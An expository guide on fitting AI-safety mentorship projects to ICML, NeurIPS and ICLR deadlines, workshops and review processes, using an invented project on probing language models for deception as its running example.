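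Nanda suggests that researchers judge whether they have anything to write up by listing what they have learned and, ideally, showing the list to someone else. They should then consider how comfortable they would be defending the evidence for each item, why other people might care, and which parts were hard to do. Ideally, he would also like them to verify every experiment worth mentioning, or at least three quarters of them, before drafting. On the invented project, that check could easily take another week.

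He gives conflicting advice on aiming for a conference. In the essay on his research process, he shares Byrnes's worry that conferences distort the choice of topic, and adds that authors may collect the evidence reviewers like instead of finding out what is true. But he advises beginners to choose projects with an obvious story, such as a new method that beats the best existing one on a standard measure. Beginners are more likely to finish such a project, but it produces a very conventional conference paper.

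Nanda prefers to do the work for its scientific value and adapt it for peer review at the end, though he acknowledges that he is in a fortunate position. His advice reflects one supervisor's experience, mostly in interpretability. A mixed team can follow it if the experiments a reviewer would expect are also good science and the team has scheduled them, but it will struggle if the student first mentions baselines in week eleven.

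### When a new model makes the question moot

Suppose that in week eight of the invented project, a developer releases a model that explains its reasoning so openly that any reader can spot its lies. The nonprofit researcher no longer has much use for a probe. The student can still make a true claim about how deception appears inside the models they tested, but she needs a new reason for readers to care. Testing the new model, if they can get access, would take three weeks and leave one week for writing.

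At this point it may be best for the partners to separate. The nonprofit researcher can write his one-page conclusion and leave, while the student continues with a paper about the method. That will only work if she has the code and data, and if her claim doesn't depend on having tested the latest models.

Programmes allow for changes of direction. In 2024, MATS told fellows that they could deviate somewhat from their plan, but might need to contact the Long-Term Future Fund for advice if they changed it significantly during the extension phase. Another post in Nanda's series, *My Research Process*, recommends ruthlessly dropping less promising directions, but warns that someone who keeps switching without exploring anything properly will learn nothing. A team could agree that any partner may propose a new question before week six, after which the team will finish the question it has.

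Whole research groups change direction too. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described how his team moved away from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering models. It now favours work that it can test with today's models on proxy tasks, which stand in for important safety problems. A team that works this way will probably notice sooner when a question has stopped mattering, but it may also have to change its experiments more often.

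The student has some protection if the surprise is another team's paper. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS generally treated papers that appeared online after 1 March as contemporaneous, so it would not reject a submission because of a comparison with them. Authors still had to cite and discuss such papers and, where feasible, compare results. The rule is about papers, so it's not clear that she could rely on it if a reviewer thinks her models are out of date.

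### Negative results and unfinished ideas at NeurIPS

If the probe fails on the frontier model, the nonprofit researcher has what he needs, but the student has a negative result, which is harder to publish. NeurIPS made some room for such work in 2026 by asking main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types. These are General (which it expected most papers to use), Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, and Negative Results (NeurIPS, 2026). Reviewers use the same form for all five but interpret the criteria differently for each. A paper's type cannot change after submission, and the organizers desk-reject papers submitted under more than one type.

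The announcement says the bar for significance and originality is high for both Concept & Feasibility and Negative Results. Under the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, a negative result needs deeper analysis, through careful experiments, proofs or both, and an experiment that didn't turn out as hoped isn't enough on its own. The result must contradict something that many people believe, and it should change how researchers approach an important question. The paper doesn't have to offer a solution.

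One example in the guidelines of a result that falls short is that a linear classifier, a very simple kind of model, can't separate some data. This is provable, easy to state and important, but readers either know it already or wouldn't be surprised. NeurIPS gives *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) as one good example. The paper argued that the usual explanations of why models perform well on new data could not account for neural networks.

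The failed probe would not meet this standard yet. If most researchers already doubted that probes tested on small models would work on large ones, the result isn't surprising. If they expected success, the student still has to find out why the probe failed and rule out a mistake by her team, which might take another three weeks. Nanda considers negative results for promising hypotheses very valuable, but observes that many reviewers and researchers act as if they disagree. He adds that readers may be wary because a project can fail through incompetence or bad luck, so a failure means little without evidence that the researchers were competent.

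Promising work that ran out of time may not qualify as a Concept & Feasibility paper. The conference handbook describes the type as a high-risk, high-reward idea with "preliminary results", which seems to fit such work, but the reviewing guidelines are stricter. Although the idea may be too big to validate in one paper, the authors must still support their claims strongly, whereas a workshop paper may present ideas that are partly supported or in progress. The idea must also be highly novel and able to change how people work on an important class of problems. One of the examples is the 2017 paper on capsule networks, a new neural network design tested mainly on images of handwritten digits. A paper that adds one more probe, tested on two small models, is unlikely to qualify.

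The NeurIPS Evaluations & Datasets track may suit the failed probe better. NeurIPS gives *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) as an example of a paper that belongs there even though it reports negative results about a practical use, because its main focus is the evaluation. The student could make a similar case if the team turned its test into a careful evaluation of several existing probes on current models. The nonprofit could also use that comparison, but the team would need to plan for it well before the final weeks.

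## Fitting short projects to conference deadlines

Even a well-planned joint project can finish at a bad time of year, because it has to fit three schedules. The programme gives fellows a stipend, a desk and regular meetings with a mentor for 10 to 13 weeks. The conference takes roughly three to five months from the submission deadline to the decision. The safety organization needs the result in time for the event that makes it useful, such as a model release, a policy decision or a report to a funder.

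Programmes and conferences announce their dates months ahead, and ICML says it will not extend its deadlines under any circumstances. The safety organization often can't know its own deadline in advance, because a company may replace a model with little warning. Transformer describes safety researchers publishing their work in step with the latest model releases.

### The 2026 calendar

The dates below come from the ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR websites, except ICML's 2026 main-track decision date, which comes from a third-party listing, AI Scholar's *ICML 2026*. The last row is included because a project that ends in autumn 2026 may have to wait for ICML 2027.

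| Venue | Abstract due | Paper due | Decision | Days from paper to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026, main track | 23 January | 28 January | 30 April | 92 |
| ICML 2026, workshops | Varies | 24 April (suggested) | By 15 May | 21 |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | 4 May | 6 May | 24 September | 141 |
| NeurIPS 2026, workshops | Varies | 29 August (suggested) | By 29 September | 31 |
| ICLR 2027, main track | 18 September | 25 September | 16 December | 82 |
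| ICLR 2027, workshops | Varies | 1 February 2027 (suggested) | By 26 February 2027 | 25 |
| ICML 2027, main track | 14 January 2027 | 22 January 2027 | 3 May 2027 | 101 |

Main-track deadlines use "Anywhere on Earth" time, so a paper is on time until the date has ended everywhere in the world. In London, that is around lunchtime the next day.

Workshop dates are looser. The *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues) gives 29 August as a suggested submission date, but organizers must tell authors the outcome by 29 September. Individual workshops sometimes give authors longer. In its 2025 *Call for Papers*, the SPIGM Workshop moved its deadline from 22 to 29 August but kept the same decision date, which left its reviewers with a week less. Planning around an extension like that would be risky.

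ICLR's own pages gave two sets of dates for its 2027 conference. The author guidelines listed abstracts as due on 11 September and papers on 16 September, with decisions on 9 December. The call for papers and the conference's home page gave 18 September, 25 September and 16 December. The later dates applied. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, by Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, offered automated feedback on drafts from 11 to 18 September, before review began. With a paper deadline of 16 September, that feedback would have continued for two days after papers were due. A team that relied on the guidelines would only have finished nine days early, but if the earlier dates had applied, a team working to the later ones would have missed the deadline.

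Every author needs an account on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions. Approval can take two weeks for someone without an institutional email address, so a fellow who has left university should apply well before the programme ends.

### A project that starts on 1 June

A 12-week project that starts on Monday 1 June 2026, about when MATS's summer programme begins, ends on Monday 24 August. It starts 26 days after the NeurIPS main-track deadline. The suggested NeurIPS workshop date is five days after the project ends, and the ICLR paper deadline is 32 days after. ICLR's decision comes on 16 December, about 16 weeks after the fellows finish.

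The workshop date is less convenient than it looks because people spend those five days packing up and leaving. The schedule was tighter the year before. According to MATS's *Summer 2025* page, fellows presented their projects at a closing symposium on 22 August, the date NeurIPS had suggested for submitting workshop papers.

Meeting the ICLR deadline is harder than the 32-day gap suggests. Nanda advises starting to write a month before a conference deadline, which here means 25 August, the day after the programme ends. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, the extension phase typically begins about two weeks after the main programme, so fellows who receive an extension would have less than three weeks of funded time before the paper is due. Fellows without an extension would have to write the paper in their own time, or start writing during the programme and run fewer experiments.

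A team could submit to both a non-archival workshop and ICLR. But the workshop's decision may not arrive until 29 September, four days after the ICLR deadline, so its reviewers' comments could come too late for the ICLR submission. Unlike NeurIPS, ICLR lets authors revise their papers during the discussion with reviewers, which runs from 5 to 18 November for the 2027 conference. However, reviewers may ignore changes that go far beyond the original paper, and by then the fellows will have been gone for more than ten weeks.

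Suppose the nonprofit in this project has a grant report due on 30 September and expects the developer to replace the tested model in October. A short memo in late August would arrive before both. News of a workshop acceptance might arrive the day before the report is due. The ICLR decision would come 11 weeks after the report, by which time the team's finding would be about a model that had been replaced.

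### A project that starts in late July

A later start is much harder to fit to conference deadlines. In 2025, LASR Labs ran its summer programme from 28 July to 24 October. Research began around 4 August, after a week for choosing projects. The table compares that schedule with dates from ICLR and the other conferences.

| Deadline | Date | Where a LASR team would be |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, workshops | 22 August 2025 | Less than three weeks into its research |
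| ICLR 2026, main track | 24 September 2025 | Seven weeks into its research, with a month to go |
| ICLR 2026, blog posts | 7 December 2025 | Six weeks past the end of the programme |
| ICML 2026, main track | 28 January 2026 | 14 weeks past the end |
| ICLR 2026, workshops | 30 January 2026 | 14 weeks past the end |

A team that needed all 12 research weeks would have missed both deadlines that fell during the programme, and the NeurIPS main-track deadline had passed in the spring. The next opening at any of the three conferences was ICLR's blog-post track, but a blog post is a poor substitute for a research paper. Otherwise, the team would have had to wait until late January to submit a paper. It could then have heard from an ICLR workshop by 1 March, ICLR's notification date, or from ICML's main track on 30 April, 27 weeks after the programme ended.

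In 2026, LASR Labs started its summer programme on 20 July, eight days earlier than the year before, and the suggested NeurIPS workshop date was a week later than in 2025. This gave teams 33 days between choosing a project and that date, up from 18. That is enough time for a small result, though it would still be a struggle. The ICLR paper deadline came three weeks before the programme ended.

Programmes that end in spring fit much better. LASR's next one runs from 11 January to 9 April 2027, and MATS's *Frequently asked questions* page lists 19 January to 10 April for its winter programme. If NeurIPS keeps its deadline in early May, both groups will have nearly four weeks to turn their results into conference papers. LASR says NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. All five of LASR's 2024 papers went to NeurIPS workshops. The timing may explain part of that difference,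 but the participants, supervisors and projects changed too.

A university supervisor with a choice of cohorts should therefore check the dates before agreeing to mentor. The autumn 2026 programme at MATS, for example, starts on 28 September, three days after the ICLR paper deadline. It ends on 4 December, which leaves seven weeks, including the winter holidays, before the ICML deadline.

### How long review takes

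Hobbhahn's complaint about three-month delays is accurate for ICLR 2027 and ICML 2026, but it understates the wait at NeurIPS, which is 20 weeks. ICLR's wait is more than five weeks shorter for 2027 than it was for 2026. Papers for the 2026 conference were due on 24 September 2025, and decisions came on 22 January 2026, or 25 January according to ICLR's *Call for Papers*.

His figure leaves out the time before the deadline. From January 2026 to January 2027, the gaps between successive main-track deadlines are 98, 142 and 119 days. If a team finishes its paper on a random day in that period, the average wait for the next deadline is

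(98² + 142² + 119²) / (2 × 359) ≈ 61 days.

The gaps are squared because a team is more likely to finish during a long gap, and will then wait longer on average. Review adds 104 days on average, weighting each conference by the length of the gap before it. The total is about five and a half months, even if the first conference accepts the paper. Many AI results would have little useful life left by then, according to Chen and colleagues' estimate.

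Many papers will need a second attempt. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,357 of 19,525 submissions, or 27%. ICML advises authors that its 2026 paper deadline falls after ICLR's decisions, so they can resubmit a rejected paper. They had between three and six days to do so, because ICLR's pages gave different decision dates. Authors rejected by ICML then had six days before the NeurIPS paper deadline. Authors rejected by NeurIPS had one day before the ICLR paper deadline, and the ICLR abstract deadline had already passed.

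The project that started in June would have more time. If ICLR rejected its paper on 16 December, the team would have 37 days to improve it before ICML's January deadline. It would then hear back on 3 May 2027, 11 months after the project began. Under ICLR's one-paper limit, though, two fellows without a published co-author would have to choose between resubmitting a rejected paper and submitting a new one. In a post explaining its submission limits, ICLR acknowledges that they may constrain junior researchers with a backlog of good papers that suffered from poor reviews.

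The same post defends review partly as an incentive to make findings robust and comprehensive before others read them. That gives the student a better reason to accept delay than it gives the nonprofit researcher.

### Ways to cope, and their costs

A team can choose a workshop date first and plan backward from it. To leave a month for writing before 29 August, the team on the June project would start writing on 29 July, in the ninth week. In the MATS stream that includes mentors from Anthropic and Redwood Research, fellows spend about a week trying out projects and receive their assignments in the second week, which would leave around seven weeks for research before writing began. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers of four or nine pages, and a four-page paper should take less than a month to write. Even so, the team has to give up experiments, and a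 workshop paper will usually do less for the student's academic career than a main-track one.

Fellows with an extension can wait for ICML and submit a stronger paper. If a six-month extension began on 7 September 2026, ICLR's paper deadline would come after 18 days and ICML's after about four and a half months. The extra time would let fellows test larger models or repeat an experiment that looked suspicious. But the extension would end in early March, two months before ICML's decision. AI Scholar lists ICML's 2026 reviews as arriving on 24 March, with responses due on 30 March. On a similar schedule in 2027, fellows would have to answer reviewers after their funding had ended, perhaps during the first weeks of a new job. According to MATS, about three quarters of fellows continue into the extension phase, so the rest can't rely on this plan.

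Releasing a preprint as soon as the programme ends fits the organization's schedule best. ICML and ICLR both let authors post a preprint before or during review, so the June team could publish in late August and submit the same work to ICLR in September. However, the paper would be public before any outside reviewer had read it. If the baselines turn out to be wrong, the nonprofit may already have told a company to rely on the result. The authors may also lose interest in the conference version once the result is public.

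*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is a peer-reviewed journal that accepts submissions at any time. A LASR team that finished on 24 October 2025 could have submitted that week instead of waiting 14 weeks for ICML. TMLR's reviewers mainly consider whether the evidence supports the claims, and give less weight to how important the result is. This should help a careful paper with a narrow finding. An acceptance there also counts towards an author's eligibility to review for ICLR, so it could free a fellow's later teams from the one-paper limit.

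Authors who submit to a rolling journal such as TMLR still have to wait for reviewers, and they have no fixed decision date to put in a grant report or job application. Dual submission is banned, so a team that submits to TMLR in October and is still waiting in January has to miss the ICML deadline or withdraw from the journal. A student should also ask her department how it regards TMLR before she gives up a conference deadline for it.

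### Whether deadlines help or hurt the work

The usual reply to complaints like Hobbhahn's is that open-ended work may never get finished without a deadline. LASR Labs' organizers come close to making this argument in a recruiting announcement, which recommends the programme to people who want one "structured end to end" around getting a paper written and submitted. LASR's record of workshop acceptances suggests that teams can finish something presentable in 12 weeks of research. How much the deadline contributed is unknown, because LASR also selects its participants, pays them and gives them a supervisor, and there is no similar group that worked without a deadline.

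The argument also doesn't depend on a conference, since LASR's teams have to finish when the programme ends, whether or not a conference deadline is near. But a supervisor might give a team two more weeks, whereas nobody on the project can extend a main-track deadline such as ICML's. A fixed deadline can be useful when a senior partner keeps asking for one more experiment. It can also lead a team to choose a question because it will fit the time available, as Bengio's students did.

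There is little direct evidence on whether rushing makes papers worse. No study seems to have compared papers finished just before a deadline with similar papers whose authors had more time. The closest evidence comes from surveys of authors who used Google's Paper Assistant Tool shortly before submitting. Andreas and colleagues report that 35.4% of responding ICML authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results said its feedback had led them to run new experiments.

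A fair number of papers still had problems that their authors could fix late in the process. However, the surveys covered only people who chose to use the tool and respond, and some of the new experiments may have been unnecessary. An hour is also a low threshold for a significant gap. Even authors with plenty of time might have missed the same problems until someone else read the draft. The figures support finishing a week early and finding another reader more than they support avoiding deadlines.

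ICLR's call for papers tells first-time authors who are unsure whether they have done enough, or whether everything in the paper is correct, to "please keep working rather than submitting now". It asks experienced authors for their "slow science". Fellows whose stipends end in August can't easily follow that advice, but they have a reason to take it seriously. ICLR keeps every submission public with its authors' names attached, including papers that it rejects or that authors withdraw after the deadline. In 2026, ICML gave authors a choice about this for rejected papers. If a fellow rushes a weak draft to ICLR in September, future employers may be able to read both the paper and its reviews.

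## Non-archival workshops as outlets for short projects

Fellows who finish in August with a promising but incomplete result can send a short paper to a NeurIPS workshop instead of rushing the result to ICLR. They can present the paper in December and submit a longer version to a main track once they have run the missing experiments. Conferences allow this because most of their workshops are non-archival.

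### What non-archival status allows

A venue is archival if it publishes accepted papers in a journal or conference proceedings. A non-archival workshop selects papers and lets their authors present them but has no proceedings, so a workshop paper doesn't count as a previous publication when it is submitted to a conference's main track.

Under the NeurIPS 2026 handbook, "dual submissions to nonarchival workshops are permitted", so a paper can be under review at the conference and a workshop at the same time. Reviewers who recognize a submission from a workshop must not mention this, because it could reveal who wrote the paper. ICLR's 2027 ban on dual submission likewise exempts work presented at "venues that do not have publication proceedings".

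A non-archival paper can still be public. ICLR requires its 2027 workshops to post every accepted paper on OpenReview, while NeurIPS leaves that choice to each workshop's organizers. ICLR's use of "archival" in its author guidelines is confusing. Rejected papers are considered non-archival because authors may submit them elsewhere, but all submissions are considered "archival for scientific purposes" because nobody can delete them.

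Some workshops do have proceedings. The 2025 call for papers for BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, let authors submit either an archival paper of up to eight pages, which they could not then publish elsewhere, or a two-page non-archival abstract. A student who chose the archival paper would get a permanent publication but could no longer take the same result to NeurIPS. The organizers allowed authors to submit an archival paper to another venue at the same time if that venue permitted it, but NeurIPS does not.

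Moving a paper in the other direction, from a main track to a workshop, is less reliable. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues (2026) say that workshops should not include work from the main conference, even in invited talks. ICLR has been more flexible, with Araujo, Dieng and colleagues asking only, in *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, that workshops not be primarily for published work. A workshop's policy can also change. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024), at ICML, refused papers that a conference had already accepted, but the same workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited submissions of papers accepted to ICML's main track.

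If a team sent one paper to both the NeurIPS 2026 main track and a workshop at the same conference, both might therefore accept it within a few days of each other. The team would then presumably have to give up its place at the workshop.

### From proposal to poster

A workshop begins with a proposal from its organizers. For 2026, NeurIPS asked for up to three pages on the topic, speakers and schedule, and up to two on the organizers. At least two reviewers read each proposal, and the workshop chairs made the decisions.

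Organizers whose workshop proposals are accepted publish their own call for papers and set their own page limits. Four pages is a common limit for short papers, and long papers often have the same limit as main-track submissions. Araujo and colleagues also encouraged ICLR workshops to accept "tiny" papers, such as a simple idea with a test of it or a follow-up experiment on someone else's paper. They barred AI-generated papers from these tracks but allowed authors to use AI for assistance.

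Authors submit through OpenReview, as they would for the main track. Zamzmi and colleagues ask organizers to plan for three reviews of each paper and no more than three papers for each reviewer. Meeting both targets takes at least as many reviewers as submissions, which is difficult for a popular workshop. The organizers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop were still looking for reviewers the day before its deadline. Their *Reminder* (2025) asked first authors to volunteer but didn't require it.

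Workshop organizers send decisions about a month after the deadline. Most accepted authors present a poster, and a few give a talk. The 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepted 93 papers and included an hour of longer talks by authors, an hour of short ones and two hour-long poster sessions.

A workshop paper gets about as many reviews as a main-track paper, but much less happens after the reviews come in. In the NeurIPS main track, authors can answer each review in up to 10,000 characters, a further discussion follows, and an area chair weighs the reviews. NeurIPS doesn't ask workshops to provide anything similar. If a workshop reviewer misreads a table, the authors may have no way to point this out before the poster session.

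NeurIPS also restricts who can submit to a workshop. In 2026, a workshop's organizers could not submit papers to it, and neither could anyone with a personal conflict of interest with them, such as their PhD students. The main-track handbook counts co-authors from the past three years as personal conflicts. If workshops apply that definition, a mentor's current fellows and many of her past ones can't submit to a workshop she helps organize, even if it is the obvious one for their project. This could easily happen in a small field. Nanda, a frequent supervisor, co-organized the 2024 interpretability workshop.

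### Workshops on safety, interpretability and governance

The table lists workshops from 2025 and 2026 on topics close to AI safety. It leaves out many that deal mainly with privacy, robustness or fairness, and the boundary is partly subjective.

| Conference | Workshops |
|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment; Building Trust in Language Models and Applications |
| ICML 2025 | Technical AI Governance; Actionable Interpretability |
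| NeurIPS 2025 | Mechanistic Interpretability; Regulatable ML |
| ICLR 2026 | Agents in the Wild; Principled Design for Trustworthy AI |
| ICML 2026 | Mechanistic Interpretability; Technical AI Governance Research; Agents in the Wild; Failure Modes in Agentic AI; Pluralistic Alignment; Trustworthy AI for Good |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Agents in the Wild; Interpretability as a Science; Interpretability for Discovery; Interpreting Agent Behavior; Trustworthy AI Evaluation; Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems; Foundations of Language Model Security; Trustworthy AI for Good |

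*Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024) called the event the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability and a late sign that universities were accepting the field. The workshop allowed papers of four or eight pages that year. According to ICML, the second workshop, at NeurIPS 2025, drew more than 600 people. Submissions more than doubled for the third, held seven months later.

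The Agents in the Wild workshop covers the safety and security of AI systems that act on their own, for example by booking a trip through a web browser. ICML reports that the first edition, at ICLR 2026, had 235 submissions and an expected attendance of 800. The workshop returned at ICML in July and is due to run again at NeurIPS in December.

These numbers don't give an acceptance rate for either workshop. The interpretability workshop published its 93 acceptances without the number of submissions, and the figure for Agents in the Wild covers only submissions.

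The governance workshop is smaller and newer. It covers technical work that supports AI governance, such as evaluations and access controls, and began at ICML 2025 (ICML, *Workshop on Technical AI Governance*, 2025). Trustworthy AI for Good is broader and aims to bring safety researchers together with people who work on policy or on AI for social good, according to its call for papers, *ICML 2026 Workshop* (2026).

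SoLaR, a NeurIPS workshop on socially responsible language modelling, is an older example. One edition, listed in SoLaR Workshop's *List of accepted papers*, had invited talks on interpretability, attacks on language models, culture and law. A safety project can fit a workshop like this even if the workshop's title doesn't mention safety.

### Planning around a workshop that may not be held

Workshop organizers compete for a place every year. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals, or 22%, and ICML accepted 44 of 247, or 18%. Neu and Paquette (2026), who selected the ICML workshops, report in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that ICML had received only about 150 proposals the year before. They were confident that all of the roughly 70 shortlisted proposals would have made great workshops, so they turned down about 26 good ones for lack of space. They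 admit that some final choices reflected their personal taste.

A workshop's past success does little to get it accepted again. NeurIPS and ICLR both say that belonging to a series neither helps nor hurts a proposal. Neu and Paquette sometimes had to choose between a returning group and a new one that proposed the same topic, and they decided case by case.

The NeurIPS 2026 workshop list does not include SoLaR, Technical AI Governance or the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which had drawn hundreds of people the previous year. The organizers may not have applied, but the effect on a mentorship programme would be the same. If a programme had told fellows starting on 1 June to aim for the interpretability workshop, they would have learned that they needed another plan when NeurIPS notified organizers on 11 July. By then they would have been at the end of their sixth week, with seven weeks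 left before the suggested submission date.

They would have found one fairly easily. If each proposal had an independent 22% chance, a team whose work suited five of them would have about a 72% chance of seeing at least one accepted:

1 − (1 − 102/454)⁵ ≈ 0.72.

The true chance is probably higher for a popular subject. The chairs try to balance research areas, so they are unlikely to reject every proposal on interpretability and may accept one or two. In 2026 they chose both Interpretability as a Science and Interpretability for Discovery.

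A governance project would be harder to place. Apart from one on how conferences should govern themselves, none of the 102 workshops has AI governance in its title. Trustworthy AI for Good might take the paper, since its organizers wanted governance researchers for the ICML edition. Otherwise the team could wait for ICLR 2027, which won't choose its workshops until late November. The governance workshop's organizers argued in their proposal for a second edition that the field "lacks a consistent, dedicated venue", and this remains true for anyone finishing a project in autumn.

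Location can be a problem too. NeurIPS 2026 will be held in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, and its workshops are in person. The Interpretability as a Science workshop is in Sydney, a long and expensive trip from Berkeley or London for a fellow whose stipend ended in August.

A programme can reduce these risks by promising funders or fellows a four-page paper without naming a workshop. Many workshops accept that length, so a team can write most of the paper before choosing where to submit.

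### From a workshop to a main track

The 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop gave three prizes and two honourable mentions. At least four of those five papers later appeared in a conference's main track, but the workshop played a smaller part in this than the order of events suggests. Three of them, *InversionView*, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* and *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning*, appeared at NeurIPS 2024. The NeurIPS deadline was 22 May, a week before the workshop's, so these papers had already been submitted to the conference, and the workshop gave them a second audience during review.

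The first-prize paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park, Choe and colleagues, took longer. It is about how a language model represents categories such as "mammal" and the relation between a category and its members. In a June 2024 preprint, the team tested its theory on 957 concepts in Google's Gemma models. The workshop took place in late July, and the team had until 1 October to submit to ICLR 2025, which accepted the paper.

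The later version also tests the theory on Meta's LLaMA-3 and presents it more explicitly as an extension of earlier work on simpler concepts. The PhD student in the invented probe project had planned the same kind of addition. Feedback from the workshop or from ICLR's reviewers may have prompted the change, or the authors may have planned it from the start.

A second case is *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, by Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, which was a contributed talk at SoLaR in December 2024 and appeared in ICLR's main track the following year. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers found that an image designed to jailbreak one model rarely worked on others. When they first released the preprint in July 2024, its title was a question about when such images transfer, but by the time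 of the workshop they had changed it to state the negative finding.

Here too, the authors submitted to ICLR before giving the workshop talk. Their paper shows how much evidence a negative result may need. They tested more than 40 models, whereas the team with the failed probe had two small models and a disappointing test on a third.

These papers are atypical because the organizers had chosen all of them for a prize or a talk. Nobody seems to have checked how many of the other 88 papers from the interpretability workshop reached a main track.

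### Feedback, contacts and credit

Workshop reviewers are more likely to know the subject. A research group at Heidelberg University (2026) reports that ICML's main track received 23,918 submissions that year, and it is hard to match so many papers with specialists. An interpretability workshop can recruit interpretability researchers, who may recognize that someone tried the same probe two years earlier.

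They may also be more open to unfinished results. In 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop welcomed replications, critiques and even inconclusive work, but said it would reject papers that hid or played down important limitations. The failed probe would be unlikely to meet NeurIPS's standard for negative results, but it could make a good workshop paper if the team explained how few models it had tested.

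The team is unlikely to get detailed advice from reviewers, though. Reviewers have only a few weeks and don't have to read appendices, where short papers put much of their evidence. A workshop whose submissions have doubled may also have to use less experienced reviewers. For the project that began in June, written comments and anything the fellows learned at the December poster session would mainly be useful for an ICML submission in January.

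Meeting people may matter more to the nonprofit researcher. *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025* (TAIG @ ICML, 2025) reports that at least 225 people signed up for a social event after the first governance workshop. In one afternoon, he could meet academics who don't read forum posts, as well as staff from the companies he wants to persuade.

A safety organization can also use a workshop as its main outlet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, describes its six papers at the 2026 governance workshop in *Summary* (2026). One examines whether developers could evade controls on computing hardware by training a model on many scattered machines. A policy argument like that depends on technical claims, and the people best able to correct them are already at the conference. The workshop lets MIRI reach those readers without turning the argument into a main-track paper.

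The PhD student gets less from a workshop paper. Direct evidence on how hiring committees weigh workshop papers is lacking, but how research institutes advertise their work gives some indication. Mila (2026) announced 82 papers at the main ICML conference, which it listed by title, and "dozens more during workshops".

ICLR's one-paper rule refers to papers "accepted for publication", and a workshop without proceedings doesn't publish papers in that sense. Two fellows who have only workshop papers would therefore probably still face the one-paper limit.

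A workshop acceptance can't help with the main-track submission either, since authors have to leave it out to stay anonymous.

### Whether acceptance is a sign of quality

Programmes and fellows often cite workshop acceptances as evidence that a project went well. How much an acceptance can show depends on how many papers the workshop turns away. By Bayes' rule,

P(good | accepted) = P(accepted | good) × P(good) / P(accepted) ≤ P(good) / P(accepted).

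The inequality holds because a workshop can at most accept every good paper. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of submissions are good and the workshop accepts 70% of what it receives. Even with perfect reviewers, an accepted paper would have at most a 29% chance of being good, compared with 20% for any submission. A main track that accepted 25% of the same papers could raise the chance to 80%. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the true improvement would be smaller in both cases.

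The comparison is a little unfair to workshops, because they don't receive the same papers as a main track. Some submissions are already under review at NeurIPS, and specialists may judge them better than a main-track reviewer from another area. But without an acceptance rate, an outsider can't calculate even the upper limit. Acceptance does show that the fellows finished a paper and that someone in the field thought it worth discussing.

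A workshop prize is a better sign of quality than acceptance alone. In 2024, the interpretability workshop gave prizes to about 5% of its accepted papers, and main-track reviewers later accepted most of those. The sample is tiny, and three of the papers were ready for a conference before the workshop reviewed them, so this mainly suggests that both sets of reviewers recognized the same strong work.

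The label can also mislead people outside the field. A donor who reads that a workshop paper was "accepted at NeurIPS" may assume it passed main-track review. A programme can avoid this by naming the workshop and asking its organizers for the acceptance rate, which they will know even if they haven't published it.

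## From mentorship-programme project to conference paper

MATS's summer 2025 programme ended with a symposium where all 98 fellows contributed to a poster session and ten teams gave short talks (Michala, Filan and Kidd, *MATS 8.0 Research Projects*, 2025). One interesting result can be enough for a poster, but a main-track paper also needs the experiments a reviewer would ask for, nine pages of argument, and someone who can still answer questions about it months later, when most of the people who did the work may have left.

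### The work left after the last week

Suppose the team whose project began on 1 June 2026 wants to submit to ICLR. The two fellows leave on 24 August, and the paper is due on 25 September. That deadline comes from ICLR's call for papers, which overrides the earlier dates in its author guidelines.

The missing experiments come first, and they need computing power. MATS reports that its winter 2027 programme offers fellows on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing, on top of a $6,400 stipend. A fellow who leaves without an extension loses both, and someone then has to run the larger models on a university cluster or pay for them privately. Before access ends, the team should copy its code, trained probes, stored model activity and the settings behind every figure. When MATS asked fellows from its spring 2024 extension phase what technical resources they would have liked, some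 named help with storing experimental results and keeping software consistent across a team.

Whoever expects to be first author usually does the writing. Mentors tend to be less available by this stage, and the spring 2024 fellows advised their successors to plan for "potential mentor absence". MATS employs research managers, who meet fellows regularly and help with planning and conference submissions. Fellows found them more helpful in the extension than in the main programme, largely because their mentors were less involved by then. A fellow without an extension may have neither a research manager nor an available mentor while writing the paper.

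Submitting a paper takes little work, but it fixes the author list. ICLR accepts no new names after the abstract deadline on 18 September. If the team later asks another student to run experiments for the reviewers, she can't become an author of that submission, however much she does. After the abstract deadline, ICLR also asks authors to register as reviewers. If a paper has any qualified authors, at least one of them must register, or ICLR will desk-reject it. A mentor with three or more submissions must review at least six papers, and if she hasn't finished by the rebuttal stage, ICLR may reject her submissions, including the fellows' paper.

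At ICLR, authors have two weeks to reply to reviews in the rebuttal, and revised versions may have a tenth page for new results. A fellow with a new job can write replies in the evening, but she can't easily repeat an experiment on a machine she can no longer use. In August, the team should agree on who will be free for those two weeks and who will pay for computing.

If ICLR accepts the paper, the authors prepare a camera-ready version, the final text with their names restored. According to its author guidelines, ICLR will provide instructions in mid-February. Preparing this version may take only a day or two, unless the authors promised the reviewers substantial changes.

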